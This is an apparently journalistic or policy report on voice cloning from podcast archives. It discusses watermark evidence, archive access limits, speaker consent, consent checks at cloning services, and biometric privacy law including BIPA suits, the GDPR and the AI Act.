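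Finding a watermark is fairly good evidence that a particular system processed the clip, though not that anyone meant to deceive. The economist might have used a licensed clone of her own voice to correct a mistake in an audiobook. Not finding one says much less. Suppose that 40% of fakes come from services that add watermarks and that 90% of those marks survive. The share of fakes with a detectable mark is

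0.4 × 0.9 = 36%

and the other 64% have none, just like nearly all real recordings. If a clip had a 50% chance of being fake before the test, a missing mark lowers this only to about 39%. Goldstein and Sattar suggest that banks could treat a missing mark as a reason to investigate a call, but on a bank's phone line almost every genuine customer would lack one too.

A missing provenance record is weak evidence of a fake as long as few publishers sign their recordings. If 5% of genuine podcast clips had a valid record and no fakes did, a missing record would raise the chance that a clip is fake from 50% to only 51%.

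### What archive operators could change

The operator of a speaker-labelled archive can't withdraw the original podcasts. Descript, which sells audio-editing software, says in *Deepfakes* that public podcast feeds provide hours of clean voice recordings by design. Restricting an archive therefore removes only the convenience of having the speech sorted, and journalists, researchers and deaf users lose some of that convenience too.

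| Measure | What it makes harder for an impersonator | Main cost to other users | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text without bulk audio | Collecting ready-sorted reference audio | Researchers can't study how people speak | Yes, by Litterer and colleagues; Particle also supplies mainly text |
| Download limits | Collecting many voices quickly | Researchers can't get whole collections | Proposal; Particle sells its full feed separately |
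| Vetting of large customers | Anonymous bulk access | Delays, especially for freelancers | Proposal |
| Private voiceprints | Finding a person in unlabelled recordings | Outsiders can't check how voices got their names | In part; Hive's service returns names and scores |
| Removal on request | Searching by name | Gaps in the public record | Yes, by Litterer and colleagues, for podcast creators only |
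| Access logs | Searching without leaving a trace | Reporters' searches could reveal a story | Proposal |

Leaving out the audio doesn't disadvantage deaf users, and journalists can still check quotations against the original episode. But the timestamps that help journalists find the right minute also help impersonators find it. Other suppliers also still offer audio. AWS's *Multilingual Podcast Audio Dataset (Single & Dual Channel)*, a listing on Amazon's marketplace, advertises over 57,000 hours of podcast audio for training speech systems, though it doesn't mention speakers' names.

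Download limits can hurt the wrong people. Imagine an archive that lets each user download ten minutes of audio a day. At 30 seconds a person, an impersonator could collect 20 voices a day and have 100 in less than a week. A researcher who needed 1,000 hours would have to wait

60,000 minutes / 10 minutes a day = 6,000 days

or more than 16 years. Exempting approved researchers would solve this, but then the operator has to vet them. Particle already asks customers who want its complete feed to get in touch, according to hunted.space, but this is a sales arrangement and not a safety check. Someone with one target would need only an individual subscription, or the free trial.

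Keeping voiceprints private protects against theft of the database. It does less if the public can upload a recording and get a name back, since that match is what makes a voiceprint useful. A stricter approach is to withhold the names too. django-cast, a podcast publishing program, removes speaker labels that are not meant for the public from the transcripts it shows to readers. This could protect a panellist whose name appears nowhere else, but it also stops journalists from finding out what that panellist said.

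Removal requests need similar care. Podsqueeze, a commercial transcription service, lists access for deaf and hard-of-hearing people among its uses. If an archive deleted a whole transcript because one guest objected, deaf users might lose their only way to follow the episode, while an impersonator could still listen to it. Deleting only the guest's profile would cause less harm, although a text search for the guest's name might still find the transcript. Copies already downloaded would remain in either case.

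An archive's access log could show who had looked up a lawyer in the weeks before someone cloned his voice. It would not help if the fraudsters had taken recordings from a video site, and it might also name reporters who were investigating his firm. Deleting entries after a few months would limit the damage from a leak but could destroy evidence of a fraud that nobody had noticed yet.

EPFL describes a more drastic option, altering recordings so that the words stay clear but the speaker is hard to identify. Heavier alteration disguises the voice better but degrades the sound. The method could suit medical recordings or voice assistants, but people use a podcast archive to check whether the economist said something, and they need her real voice for that.

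Operators can also help the people in their archives directly. Particle's guest alerts can arrive in real time, according to Public APIs. An economist who set one up for her own name might learn within hours that a podcast had published an interview she never gave. The alert would not cover a fake video outside the podcast feeds or an impersonator's phone call to her bank.

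## What speakers agreed to and what cloning services check

Each time the economist accepted a podcast invitation, she agreed to be recorded and to let the host publish the conversation. Whether she agreed to anything more depends on what she signed, and guests on small shows often sign nothing. She and the host may never have thought about archives or voice clones.

### Five permissions

People who talk about a speaker's "consent" may mean any of five permissions:

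- to be recorded
- to have the recording published
- to be indexed by name, so that a search for her returns her words from many shows
- to have a voiceprint made
- to be cloned

A person can reasonably give some of these permissions and refuse others. A whistleblower might agree to be recorded but want a lawyer to hear the recording before anyone publishes it. An academic might be glad to have a panel discussion online but object to a profile that lists it beside an interview about her divorce.

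Different people also need the economist's permission at different stages. She has at least spoken to the hosts who record and publish her, but the archive operator who indexes the recordings and the stranger who clones her voice have probably never contacted her.

### What a guest release covers

A guest release is a short contract between a podcast and its guest. It typically lets the podcast record, edit and distribute the conversation in any medium, without payment or a time limit, and use the guest's name and picture for promotion. It rarely mentions voiceprints. The host can also put the guest's name in the episode title, where an archive's software will find it, but this doesn't give another company permission to compile a profile of the guest.

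Cloning is harder to judge, because broadly worded releases can predate the technology. Suppose her release allows the podcast to use her voice "in any technology now known or later invented". The host might take this as permission to use a clone to correct a number she misstated, or to publish a Spanish edition in her voice. She could answer that she agreed to new ways of distributing the conversation, not to new speech. Either way, the contract is with the podcast, so a stranger gets no rights from it unless the podcast passes some on.

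Nobody appears to have surveyed podcast release forms, so the closest evidence comes from professional voice actors, who sign contracts for the use of their voices. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, interviewed 20 of them for about an hour each. One was the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. The contract covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity", and the actor had not asked a lawyer to read it. The voice later appeared in adverts, explainer videos and a video game, but the actor received no further pay. The actor learned from a daughter and a friend that other companies were renting the voice.

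Another actor described an audiobook contract that allowed voice replication in an attachment the publisher signed and the actor never saw. A third had a "No-AI" clause in a video game contract, but the developers never saw it and synthesised the voice.

One participant said, "We have signed away the right to the performance and not the voice print." This is close to the distinction between publishing a recording and making a voiceprint from it. But Sharma and colleagues add that actors often talk about owning their voices without fully understanding what this involves.

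In another case from the study, a large technology company used AI to translate a podcaster's voice into another language without a clear opt-in, and the podcaster obstructed the feature by adding background audio. The paper lists this under two different participants, so these may be one case or two.

Twenty interviews can show what goes wrong but not how often. Some of the incidents are only suspected. One woman heard a voice like hers in a political advert she had never recorded, and it could have been a clone, an old audition or someone who sounds like her. Voice actors also differ from podcast guests. Some have agents, and several attach a standard AI clause drawn up by NAVA, an American association of voice actors. The economist doesn't earn her living from her voice, but she is also less likely to negotiate over a one-page form ten minutes before an interview.

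### Why a Creative Commons licence leaves questions open

A Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and share a work on stated conditions, such as crediting its creator. All the podcasts in the NaturalVoices dataset have one. These licences make it much easier to build a dataset lawfully, but they deal mainly with copyright, and licensors can only grant rights they hold. Sharma and colleagues note that American copyright generally protects a particular recording, not the voice in it.

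Version 4.0 of the licences expressly excludes privacy and publicity rights, but the person granting the licence promises not to use any such rights of their own to block the uses it allows. If a host releases an episode this way, the promise limits the host's rights over their own voice but doesn't bind the economist, who granted no licence.

A researcher could then copy the episode and cut it into clips without infringing copyright, but might still need the economist's agreement to make a voiceprint, because some laws require the speaker's consent. A licence that forbids commercial use would do little to protect the economist from fraud, because only the copyright owner can enforce that condition and a fraudster will ignore it.

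| Permission | Typical guest release | Creative Commons licence |
|---|---|---|
| To be recorded | Yes | No, the recording already exists |
| To have the recording published | Yes, by the podcast | Yes, by anyone, as far as copyright goes |
| To be indexed by name | In part, since the podcast may use her name | Covers copying the words, not her privacy |
| To have a voiceprint made | Rarely mentioned | Outside the licence |
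| To be cloned | Often silent, or broad enough to argue over | Outside the licence |

### How people reuse open feeds

Most podcasts have no Creative Commons licence, so copyright restricts who may republish them. But their feeds are open to any software, which makes them easy to copy. Podnews' *The podcast hoster helping people to copy your show* (2026) reported in October that the hosting company Spreaker was letting people copy well-known shows, host the copies and sell adverts in them. It found more than 1,700 duplicated shows, some from large publishers such as Vox Media and SiriusXM. A copy of podcaster Lisa Lacy's show was in the charts within five days.

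Some of the duplicates are legitimate. The chief executive of Spreaker's owner replied in Podnews' *Triton Digital's Spreaker commits to fighting unauthorized podcast copies* (2026) that many belong to shows changing hosts or running a second feed with different adverts. Neither side has published a breakdown, so the number of stolen shows among the 1,700 is unknown. Spreaker plans to email the owner listed in the original feed whenever somebody imports a show, and to require an extra approval before a suspected duplicate can earn money. It hopes to have these checks working by the end of the year.

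Podnews' *A Code of Practice for podcast migrations* (2026) similarly asks all hosting companies to refuse to import a show whose feed carries a "locked" tag, and to let nobody earn money from an imported show until the old feed redirects to the new one. The redirect works as an identity check because setting it up needs the original owner's permission. Spreaker and three other companies have signed, including RSS.com, which hosted the fake episodes of Sanderson Jones's podcast. The check might not have helped Jones, because the hijacker had broken into his account and could presumably have set up the redirect.

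The copied shows contain genuine speech, so they aren't evidence of cloning. They do show that an interview a guest allowed one podcast to publish can be republished elsewhere by someone the guest has never heard of. If the economist persuaded a host to withdraw an old interview, a copy could remain on another service, and an archive that collects feeds could index it again. The "locked" tag wouldn't prevent this, because it is only a request to hosting companies not to import a show. It doesn't restrict downloading an episode, transcribing it or making a voiceprint from it. The warning email goes to the podcast's owner, so a guest might never learn of the copy.

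### Whether an archive should need permission

Defenders of open archives argue that people should be able to examine what others have said in public. Their case is strongest for officials. Suppose a finance minister promises on a podcast in March not to raise a tax, then in October denies having said so. A reporter with an archive that names its speakers could find the passage in a minute. If the archive needed ministers' consent, those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse.

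Researchers would have a related problem, since a collection of willing speakers may not represent podcasts as a whole. Asking everyone would also take a long time. Litterer and colleagues' software found 535,000 guest names in two months of episodes. Some are repeat appearances, but at one minute for each name, asking would take

535,000 minutes / 60 ≈ 8,900 hours

or more than four years of full-time work. Software could send the messages, but it would first need everyone's address. Deaf users would meanwhile lose access to any transcript whose speakers did not answer.

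Critics reply that agreeing to an interview isn't agreeing to a searchable profile, much less a clone. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity clarifies this objection. It holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it to another setting can violate their privacy even if it was never secret. For example, the economist might have told a small parenting podcast about her son's illness, which is the kind of story its listeners would expect. A search for her name puts the story beside her views on interest rates, where an employer or an impersonator preparing a call can find it. A guest who recorded an interview in 2012 also had no reason to consider cloning.

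The two sides disagree less once they say which permission they mean. Accountability is a good reason to index officials' public statements by name. It is a weaker reason to make voiceprints, although one might reveal that a minister is the unnamed speaker in a leaked recording. It is no reason to clone voices, because nobody needs synthetic speech to check what a minister said. Fear of cloning is likewise a weak reason to restrict a text index, since any single interview contains enough reference audio to make a clone.

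The remaining dispute is mainly about people with little public power, such as a junior academic who once sat on a panel. An archive makes a bigger difference to how easily strangers can find her, and the public has less need to hold her to account. An operator could reasonably let guests like her remove their profiles while refusing the same request from a minister. The economist would be a difficult case because she holds no office, but if she once advised the government on a policy that failed, she has much the same motive as the minister to hide her old interviews.

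### Paying volunteers instead of collecting celebrities

Researchers who study deepfakes also have to decide whether to ask. For Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, in *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, the answer was to recruit 500 people through a website for research volunteers. Each gave consent for their recordings to appear in a public dataset without any other identifying information, and received $7 for responding to between 32 and 35 prompts. The payments came to

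500 × $7 = $3,500

before any fees or staff time, and produced more than 50 hours of real footage. The first two prompts existed to supply speech for cloning, about 30 seconds on average, which the researchers gave to three commercial services.

The volunteers therefore agreed to be recorded and to have the recordings published, but they did not have to agree to be indexed by name. VoxCeleb, by contrast, labels celebrities' speech from YouTube with their names. Barrington and colleagues compared their dataset with 14 others used in deepfake research. They listed three as having participants' consent, one as having partial consent and ten as having none. The ten include Celeb-DF, which contains videos of 59 people.

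DeepSpeak's low cost makes it harder to argue that asking speakers for consent is impractical in general research on detectors. But volunteers can't replace prominent people in every study. A detector that relies on how one politician pronounces vowels needs that politician's speech, and the politician might veto the research if consent were required. Volunteers speaking into their own computers also don't sound much like guests at a noisy live podcast.

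### How a cloning service can check

Whatever the economist agreed to earlier, a cloning company can still require her permission before it clones her voice. The easiest way is to have the customer tick a box declaring a right to use the voice. This doesn't stop customers who lie, but it reminds honest ones of the rule and gives the company grounds to close an account.

Some companies ask for a recorded statement or show a script for the speaker to read aloud. For the reading to prove anything, the software has to do two things:

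1. Confirm that the recording contains the words in the script. Otherwise, any speech by the economist would pass.
2. Compare a voiceprint of the reading with one of the reference audio. Otherwise, anybody could read the script for her.

The script should also be new and unpredictable each time, because forty podcast interviews are very unlikely to contain a sentence the service has just invented. The check works only if the reading is real speech, so a careful company would also test it for synthetic speech. Strict checks make cloning harder for some legitimate customers. For example, a man who has lost his speech to illness and wants a clone made from old recordings can't read a script, and would need another way to prove who he is.

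A company can also refuse to clone public figures by comparing each customer's reference audio with stored voiceprints of people on a blocked list. Long lists cause the same trouble as large archives. With 500 names and a false-match rate of 0.1%, the chance that an ordinary customer's voice matches somebody on the list is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

so the service would turn away about 39% of honest customers. A stricter threshold, with a false-match rate of 0.001%, would reduce this to 0.5%, but more clones of the listed people would get through. The company also has to make voiceprints of those people, possibly without asking them, to prevent a clone they didn't agree to. And like Hive's index of public figures, the list would probably leave out the economist and the official with one recorded conference talk.

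### The Consumer Reports test

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published an assessment of six cloning services. Its researchers easily cloned an employee's voice from publicly available audio with four of them. Brookman (2025) described the results to a US Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*.

| Service | Check on consent | Was a name or email enough to open an account? |
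|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick box or similar declaration | No |
| Speechify | Tick box or similar declaration | Yes |
| PlayHT | Tick box or similar declaration | Yes |
| Lovo | Tick box or similar declaration | Yes |
| Descript | Spoken phrase | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Spoken phrase | No |

The two columns show different protections. A spoken phrase might prevent a clone, while better account details might help the police find whoever made one. Descript had only the spoken phrase, and ElevenLabs had only the better account details. Consumer Reports thought that a customer could easily get around Descript's recorded consent statement, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

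Consumer Reports picked the six services to represent a range of practices, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all cloning services lack checks. Brookman recommended that companies require a unique script, block clones of influential people, collect credit card details to make fraudulent audio traceable, and refuse to generate phrases common in scams.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on all six, but the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, describes a retest of Speechify. The service now displayed a script for the speaker to read, which Brookman's account of the 2025 test doesn't mention, but it accepted a recording that didn't match the script. Customers also had to tick a box confirming that the voice did not belong to a celebrity or politician, but the testers still cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech. They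 had the clone repeat the message of a 2024 robocall that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The service also read out several known scam scripts without a warning.

Speechify offers some voices with permission, including those of Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow, which shows that a company can get consent to clone a voice it wants to sell. It also promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator", for which the Consumer Federation of America found no sign of a licence.

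The complaint is advocacy addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, and it doesn't include Speechify's side. Its description of what the software accepted is still useful evidence, because anyone with a Speechify account could check it. Speechify may have changed the software since. If it hasn't, its position is arguably worse than in 2025, because customers may take a script more seriously than a tick box, even if the software doesn't check what they read.

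### Models that anyone can download

A company can impose these checks because its customers' recordings pass through its computers. An openly released model runs on the user's computer, without an account or a company's approval of the voice. The developer can include a consent check, but people who have the code can remove it. A licence can forbid impersonation, but the developer usually won't know who has broken it and can't recall copies already downloaded. Many such models exist, including the 18 that Jin and colleagues tested.

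Checks by hosted services could still prevent some impersonations, because not everyone they stop will go to the trouble of installing a model. Suppose that 60% of would-be impersonators start with a hosted service, that good checks stop 80% of them, and that half of those give up. The share of all attempts that the checks prevent is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24%

If only one in ten gives up, it falls to about 5%. These figures are invented. But the share who give up has probably been shrinking, since AI models can now help people install and run software they don't understand, as one helped the hobbyist with the home-made voice index.

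## Law on collecting and indexing voiceprints

Some privacy laws apply as soon as software turns a person's speech into a voiceprint, even if nobody ever imitates that person. Cloning services that check for consent do so later, when a customer asks for a clone, and the proposed NO FAKES Act and other laws on digital replicas deal with the clone itself. An archive's legal duties to the economist may therefore depend on whether it has made a voiceprint of her or only stored her words and recordings.

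### What the Illinois act requires

The best-known American law on the subject is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually shortened to BIPA. It lists voiceprints as "biometric identifiers", along with fingerprints, retina scans and scans of face geometry, but doesn't define the word. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company or private individual must:

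- tell the person in writing that they are collecting or storing it
- tell the person in writing why, and for how long
- get a written release, which can be an electronic signature

Whoever holds the voiceprint must publish a retention policy. They must destroy the voiceprint once it has served its original purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with them, whichever comes first. They may disclose it only with consent or in a few other situations, such as under a warrant. Another clause forbids them to sell or otherwise profit from it and makes no exception for consent.

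These rules suit a company that enrols its own customers. The economist may never have dealt with the archive's operator, so it's unclear when the three-year period would start for her. The releases she signed as a podcast guest wouldn't help the operator much, because a host can't give written notice of what an unknown company will do with her voice years later.

BIPA exempts government agencies, their contractors and financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law. It has no general exemption for journalists, researchers or hobbyists, so if Illinois law applied, the person who built a voice index on a home computer would have the same duties as a large company.

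People can sue without waiting for a regulator. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. Under a 2024 amendment, collecting the same person's voiceprint repeatedly by the same method counts as one violation. An archive that negligently made a voiceprint from each of the economist's forty interviews would owe her $1,000 for collection, not $40,000. The total still grows with the number of people. For a database of 20,000 voiceprints, it could reach

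20,000 × $1,000 = $20 million

if the act protected everyone in it.

Few voiceprint cases have led to payments so far. The grocery chain Whole Foods paid $300,000 in 2023 to settle a claim by 330 warehouse workers, or about $900 each before legal fees. Meisel (2026), in *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*, describes this as the first settlement of a BIPA suit focused on voiceprints. A federal judge in Illinois has let a much larger case over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant proceed on behalf of 1.2 million users, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025). In both cases, the people suing had spoken to a system that the company ran, unlike podcast guests, who have spoken to the public.

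### The nine suits of May 2026

Between May 11 and 13, 2026, a group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine proposed class actions in the city's federal court against Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google and its parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The seven plaintiffs include Carol Marin, a television journalist for five decades, and Yohance Lacour, whose investigative podcast won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. Six of the seven joined the suits against Apple and Amazon.

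The law firm Loevy & Loevy represents the plaintiffs in all nine cases. Its *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that Google trained its voice models on public recordings of the plaintiffs and extracted their voiceprints without notice or a written release. The plaintiffs also accuse Google of having no suitable retention policy, profiting from the voiceprints, disclosing them and failing to protect them. They add claims for unjust enrichment and under Illinois laws on publicity rights and consumer protection. Besides money, they want Google to reveal where its training recordings came from and to destroy or retrain the models.

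The plaintiffs count the act's five groups of duties separately, so a negligent company could owe each person $5,000. Loevy & Loevy's *NVIDIA BIPA Complaint* (2026) supports this count by citing *Clay v. Union Pacific*, a federal appeals decision from April 2026. The 2024 amendment limits repeated claims for collection and disclosure, but it doesn't expressly limit each person to one recovery under the whole act.

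A biometric claim could also have an advantage over a copyright claim, because it might avoid the fair use defence, which allows some copying without permission. In ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*, Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, made this point about similar suits by musicians. The advantage could matter even more to a podcast guest, who often doesn't own the copyright in the episode.

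The evidence that Google used these voices is indirect. Google has disclosed that it trained one of its models on "hundreds of thousands of hours of speech data", but has not named the sources. The plaintiffs argue that their recordings are what a developer would want, since they are long, professionally produced and publicly available under the speaker's name. Recordings by thousands of other broadcasters also fit that description. The plaintiffs reply that only Google has the records that would show whether it used their voices.

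They also point out that Google's voice-cloning service makes speakers record a statement of consent, which in their view shows that Google knew it needed permission. But asking permission to imitate one chosen person is not an admission that training on a large collection of speech creates a voiceprint of everyone in it.

### The defences and the rulings so far

In late July, Google and Meta asked the court to dismiss the suits against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Both companies argue that the plaintiffs give no facts showing that anyone used their voices, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026). Google adds that it trains on licensed YouTube content, and that the complaint doesn't show that it extracted voiceprints or produced a voice the public would recognise.

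The plaintiffs had anticipated the point about YouTube. Many of them never uploaded the recordings in question, and they argue that the person who uploads an interview can't sign away the guest's biometric rights. This seems right, since BIPA requires a release from the person whose voice it is. But even if the plaintiffs are right about permission, they would still have to show that Google made a voiceprint.

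As of early December 2026, no judge appears to have ruled on these motions or on the merits of any of the nine suits. On October 20, Yelovets still described the allegations as unproven in *When a voice becomes data*.

The plaintiffs could lose before they see any of Google's records. In April 2026, a judge in the same court dismissed a suit over a photo-sharing service at Northwestern University because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that it collected biometric identifiers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). The plaintiffs may also have to show a real injury. Bloomberg Law's *Voiceprint Storage Privacy Suit Lawyers Pressed on Injury Claim* (2025) describes appeal judges repeatedly asking a lawyer what harm a company had done by storing voiceprints. The narrators have a fairly concrete answer, because publishers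 can use Google's synthetic voices instead of hiring them. The economist would find it harder to name a loss from having a voiceprint stored in a database.

In a separate suit over facial data, Meta argues that having a financial-services subsidiary brings it under the act's exemption for financial institutions, as Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports. If judges accepted this, some of the largest technology companies might be entirely exempt from the act.

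### When a recording becomes a voiceprint

The most useful ruling on this point comes from a lawsuit filed against Meta in California in 2023. Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, alleged that the company had collected her voiceprint when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her.

In June 2026, Judge Susan Illston refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that she asked whether Meta could have identified Delgado from her voice data, not whether it did. In her words, "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado's evidence that Meta had the technology to link recordings to users' identities was enough to leave the question open for trial. Illston declined to say exactly where a recording becomes a voiceprint.

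In July, Illston also refused to let Meta appeal immediately. According to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), she held that an earlier appeals decision, *Zellmer*, had already set the standard. Meta won *Zellmer* because the numerical "face signatures" at issue could not identify anyone. The same test can therefore help either side, depending on whether the data can identify someone. The Chicago judges may find Illston's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

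The test is difficult to apply to an AI model. The plaintiffs claim that Google's models contain their voiceprints, so that "the biometric data and the product are the same thing". Training adjusts a model's internal values using recordings of real voices, but those values are shared by all the speakers in the training data, and there is normally no separate entry for Carol Marin to look up or delete. Her lawyers would need to show that something in the model can identify her. A good clone of her voice made from a short clip wouldn't prove this, because zero-shot systems can imitate people who were never in their training data.

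The plaintiffs may have a better argument about training. The Nvidia complaint quotes documentation for one of the company's voice-cloning models, whose training used speaker-verification software to help rate the model's output. That software would normally have made voiceprints, and BIPA sets no minimum time that a company must keep a voiceprint for the law to apply, so even temporary ones might count. Nvidia could answer that a list of numbers with no name attached, deleted moments later, can't identify anyone.

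Whether a model contains voiceprints matters most when anyone can download it. Nvidia has published several such models, and the plaintiffs say this disclosed their voiceprints worldwide. That claim depends on the models containing voiceprints. If they do, Nvidia can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

### Whether public recordings are exempt

BIPA excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, but it doesn't mention sound recordings and has no exception for material that is already public. Even *BIPA AI*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Loevy & Loevy, accepts that a voiceprint is "different from simply recording audio". The most natural reading is that anyone may keep a recording of a public interview without a BIPA release, but needs one to make a voiceprint from it.

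The closest comparison is Clearview AI, a company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the web. In 2021 a judge in Chicago refused to dismiss a BIPA suit against it, even though the photographs were public. Clearview settled the next year and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. A settlement doesn't bind other judges, but the case shows that a claim doesn't automatically fail because the source material is public.

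An agreement with the speaker can defeat a voiceprint claim. In September 2026, a California judge dismissed another voiceprint suit against Meta because the plaintiff had authorised the use of his data when he signed up for an account (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). An archive's subscribers might agree to similar terms, but appearing on somebody else's podcast wouldn't make the economist a subscriber.

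### How far Illinois law reaches

Illinois courts generally apply a law like BIPA only to events that took place "primarily and substantially" in the state. The nine suits may have trouble meeting this test. The plaintiffs live and work in Illinois, but they say in their complaint that Google's researchers are in California, New York, New Jersey and elsewhere, and that its computers are in data centres across the country.

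They therefore argue that the voices came from Illinois, that the recordings' descriptions identified them as Chicago productions, and that Google sells the resulting products in Illinois. The first argument matters most for podcasts. If speaking in Illinois is enough for Illinois law to apply, a company that downloads episodes worldwide would have to comply with that law for some guests, or find out where each guest spoke.

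Two related disputes do not address whether an Illinois podcast is enough to bring a distant company under BIPA. In 2024 Illston applied Illinois law to Delgado's case instead of the California law Meta wanted, reasoning that Illinois would otherwise lose its protection for its own citizens (Courthouse News quotes the ruling). In one of the musicians' suits, the music company Udio argues that a website available nationwide does not give an Illinois court power over claims about how Udio developed its technology (Moreno, 2026, *Udio Urges Illinois Court To Ax AI Music Copyright Suit*).

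Suppose the economist lives in Boston, the archive is in California, and she recorded 39 of her interviews at home and one in a Chicago studio. She might have a claim under Illinois law over a voiceprint made from the Chicago interview, though a court could easily decide that one visit is too little. Her claim over the others would be much weaker. Texas also has a biometric law that covers voiceprints, as Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) notes, but she couldn't sue under it because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

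### Meetings with an AI note-taker

*Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp.*, filed in federal court in Illinois, concerns conduct closer to the ordinary work of building an archive. Fireflies.AI's software joins online meetings and produces transcripts and notes. The plaintiff alleges that the company recorded, analysed and kept participants' voices without following BIPA, according to Amundsen Davis' *Employers Beware*. One person can bring the software into a meeting, so the other participants may never have agreed to its terms.

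Podcast guests can be in the same position if the host sends the recording to a transcription service. If the service deletes the numerical summaries it used to separate the speakers, and attaches no names to them, it can argue that the summaries couldn't identify anybody. If it keeps them to recognise a guest in later recordings, it has a voiceprint in the ordinary sense of the word and could have different legal duties, even if the transcript is identical.

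### The European rules

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of an identifiable person is personal data. It becomes biometric data only after technical processing that allows or confirms that person's unique identification. Article 9 forbids processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

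An operator who only stores the economist's interviews is therefore not processing biometric data. Splitting an episode into Speaker A and Speaker B probably doesn't count either, as long as the software isn't used to identify them. Comparing Speaker B with a stored voiceprint of the economist falls under Article 9. The purpose of the processing matters more here than it did in Illston's ruling, which depended on what Meta could do with the data.

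Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The economist clearly chose to make her interviews public, and an operator might argue that the exception therefore covers her voiceprint too. But she published only speech, which the operator then turned into a tool for recognising her.

A 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice supports a narrow reading. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court accepted that he might have made that fact manifestly public, but held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. By the same logic, if the economist speaks on a panel, others might be allowed to quote the remarks but not to make a voiceprint.

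Regulators have also acted against biometric databases made from public material. In 2022, the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview €20 million over its face-recognition database. There is no obvious reason to treat voices more leniently, though a court could distinguish someone who chose to be interviewed from someone who appears in a stranger's photograph.

Even if the exception applied, the operator would need an ordinary legal basis for the processing. It would usually also have to tell people about the archive and consider their objections. National exemptions for journalism and research may relax some of these duties, so a newspaper could be in a stronger legal position than a company selling the same index to investors.

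Transcripts can also fall under Article 9, because it covers information about health, religion and political opinions. The economist may have made her own political views public, but her son didn't make his health data public when she told a parenting podcast about his illness. Indexing that passage could therefore be a problem under Article 9 even if the index contains no voiceprints.

### The British tax authority's voiceprints

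In 2017 the UK tax authority, HMRC, introduced a voice login that had callers repeat the phrase "My voice is my password". In May 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that HMRC had not told callers enough about the system or given them a proper chance to refuse. It ordered HMRC to delete the approximately five million voiceprints for which it lacked explicit consent. HMRC could keep the voiceprints of callers who had since agreed.

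Those callers had spoken directly to the organisation that made their voiceprints, and had recited a phrase about using their voice as a password. If this was not explicit consent, agreeing to a podcast interview isn't either. But the case leaves open whether archives could rely on the exception for data that people have made public. Nobody claimed that a private call to the tax office made the caller's voice public, so the regulator had no need to consider that exception.

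### A scraping ban that names only faces

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand "facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or security cameras. The ban does not mention voices, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices confirm that collecting voice samples this way is not covered.

A company could therefore download every public podcast and make voiceprints of the speakers without breaking this rule, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR. The AI Act's high-risk category also includes remote biometric identification, which is not limited to faces. A service that identified people from recordings without their involvement might fall into that category, which would bring duties such as risk management and record-keeping but not a ban.

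Police forces work under separate rules. In the EU, a separate directive lets police process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and in Illinois, BIPA doesn't apply to government agencies. From 2014 to 2018, Interpol took part in an EU-funded project to build a speaker-identification system, with a database for sharing voice samples between police in different countries. The system could compare an unknown speaker in an intercepted call with known voices, and could also use recordings from social media. A commercial archive couldn't rely on Interpol's example to justify its own database.

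### Three archives compared

The table applies these rules to three services that hold the economist's interviews. The entries for Illinois assume that its law reaches the operator.

| Service | Illinois act | GDPR | AI Act scraping ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts searchable by name | Probably outside it, if the names come from text | Personal data; extra limits on subjects such as health | Doesn't apply |
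| Recordings searchable by name | Uncertain if the operator can also match voices | Personal data; biometric only if software uses the voice to identify her | Doesn't apply |
| Searchable voiceprints | Needs notice and a written release from each person | Needs explicit consent or another exception | Doesn't apply |

The transcript index is the safest, but its operator still has to consider BIPA. If the operator stores the voice summaries from diarization with the speakers' names, the summaries might be used to identify those speakers in other recordings, even if the public sees only text. Deleting the summaries promptly would reduce the risk but might not remove it, because BIPA regulates collection as well as storage.

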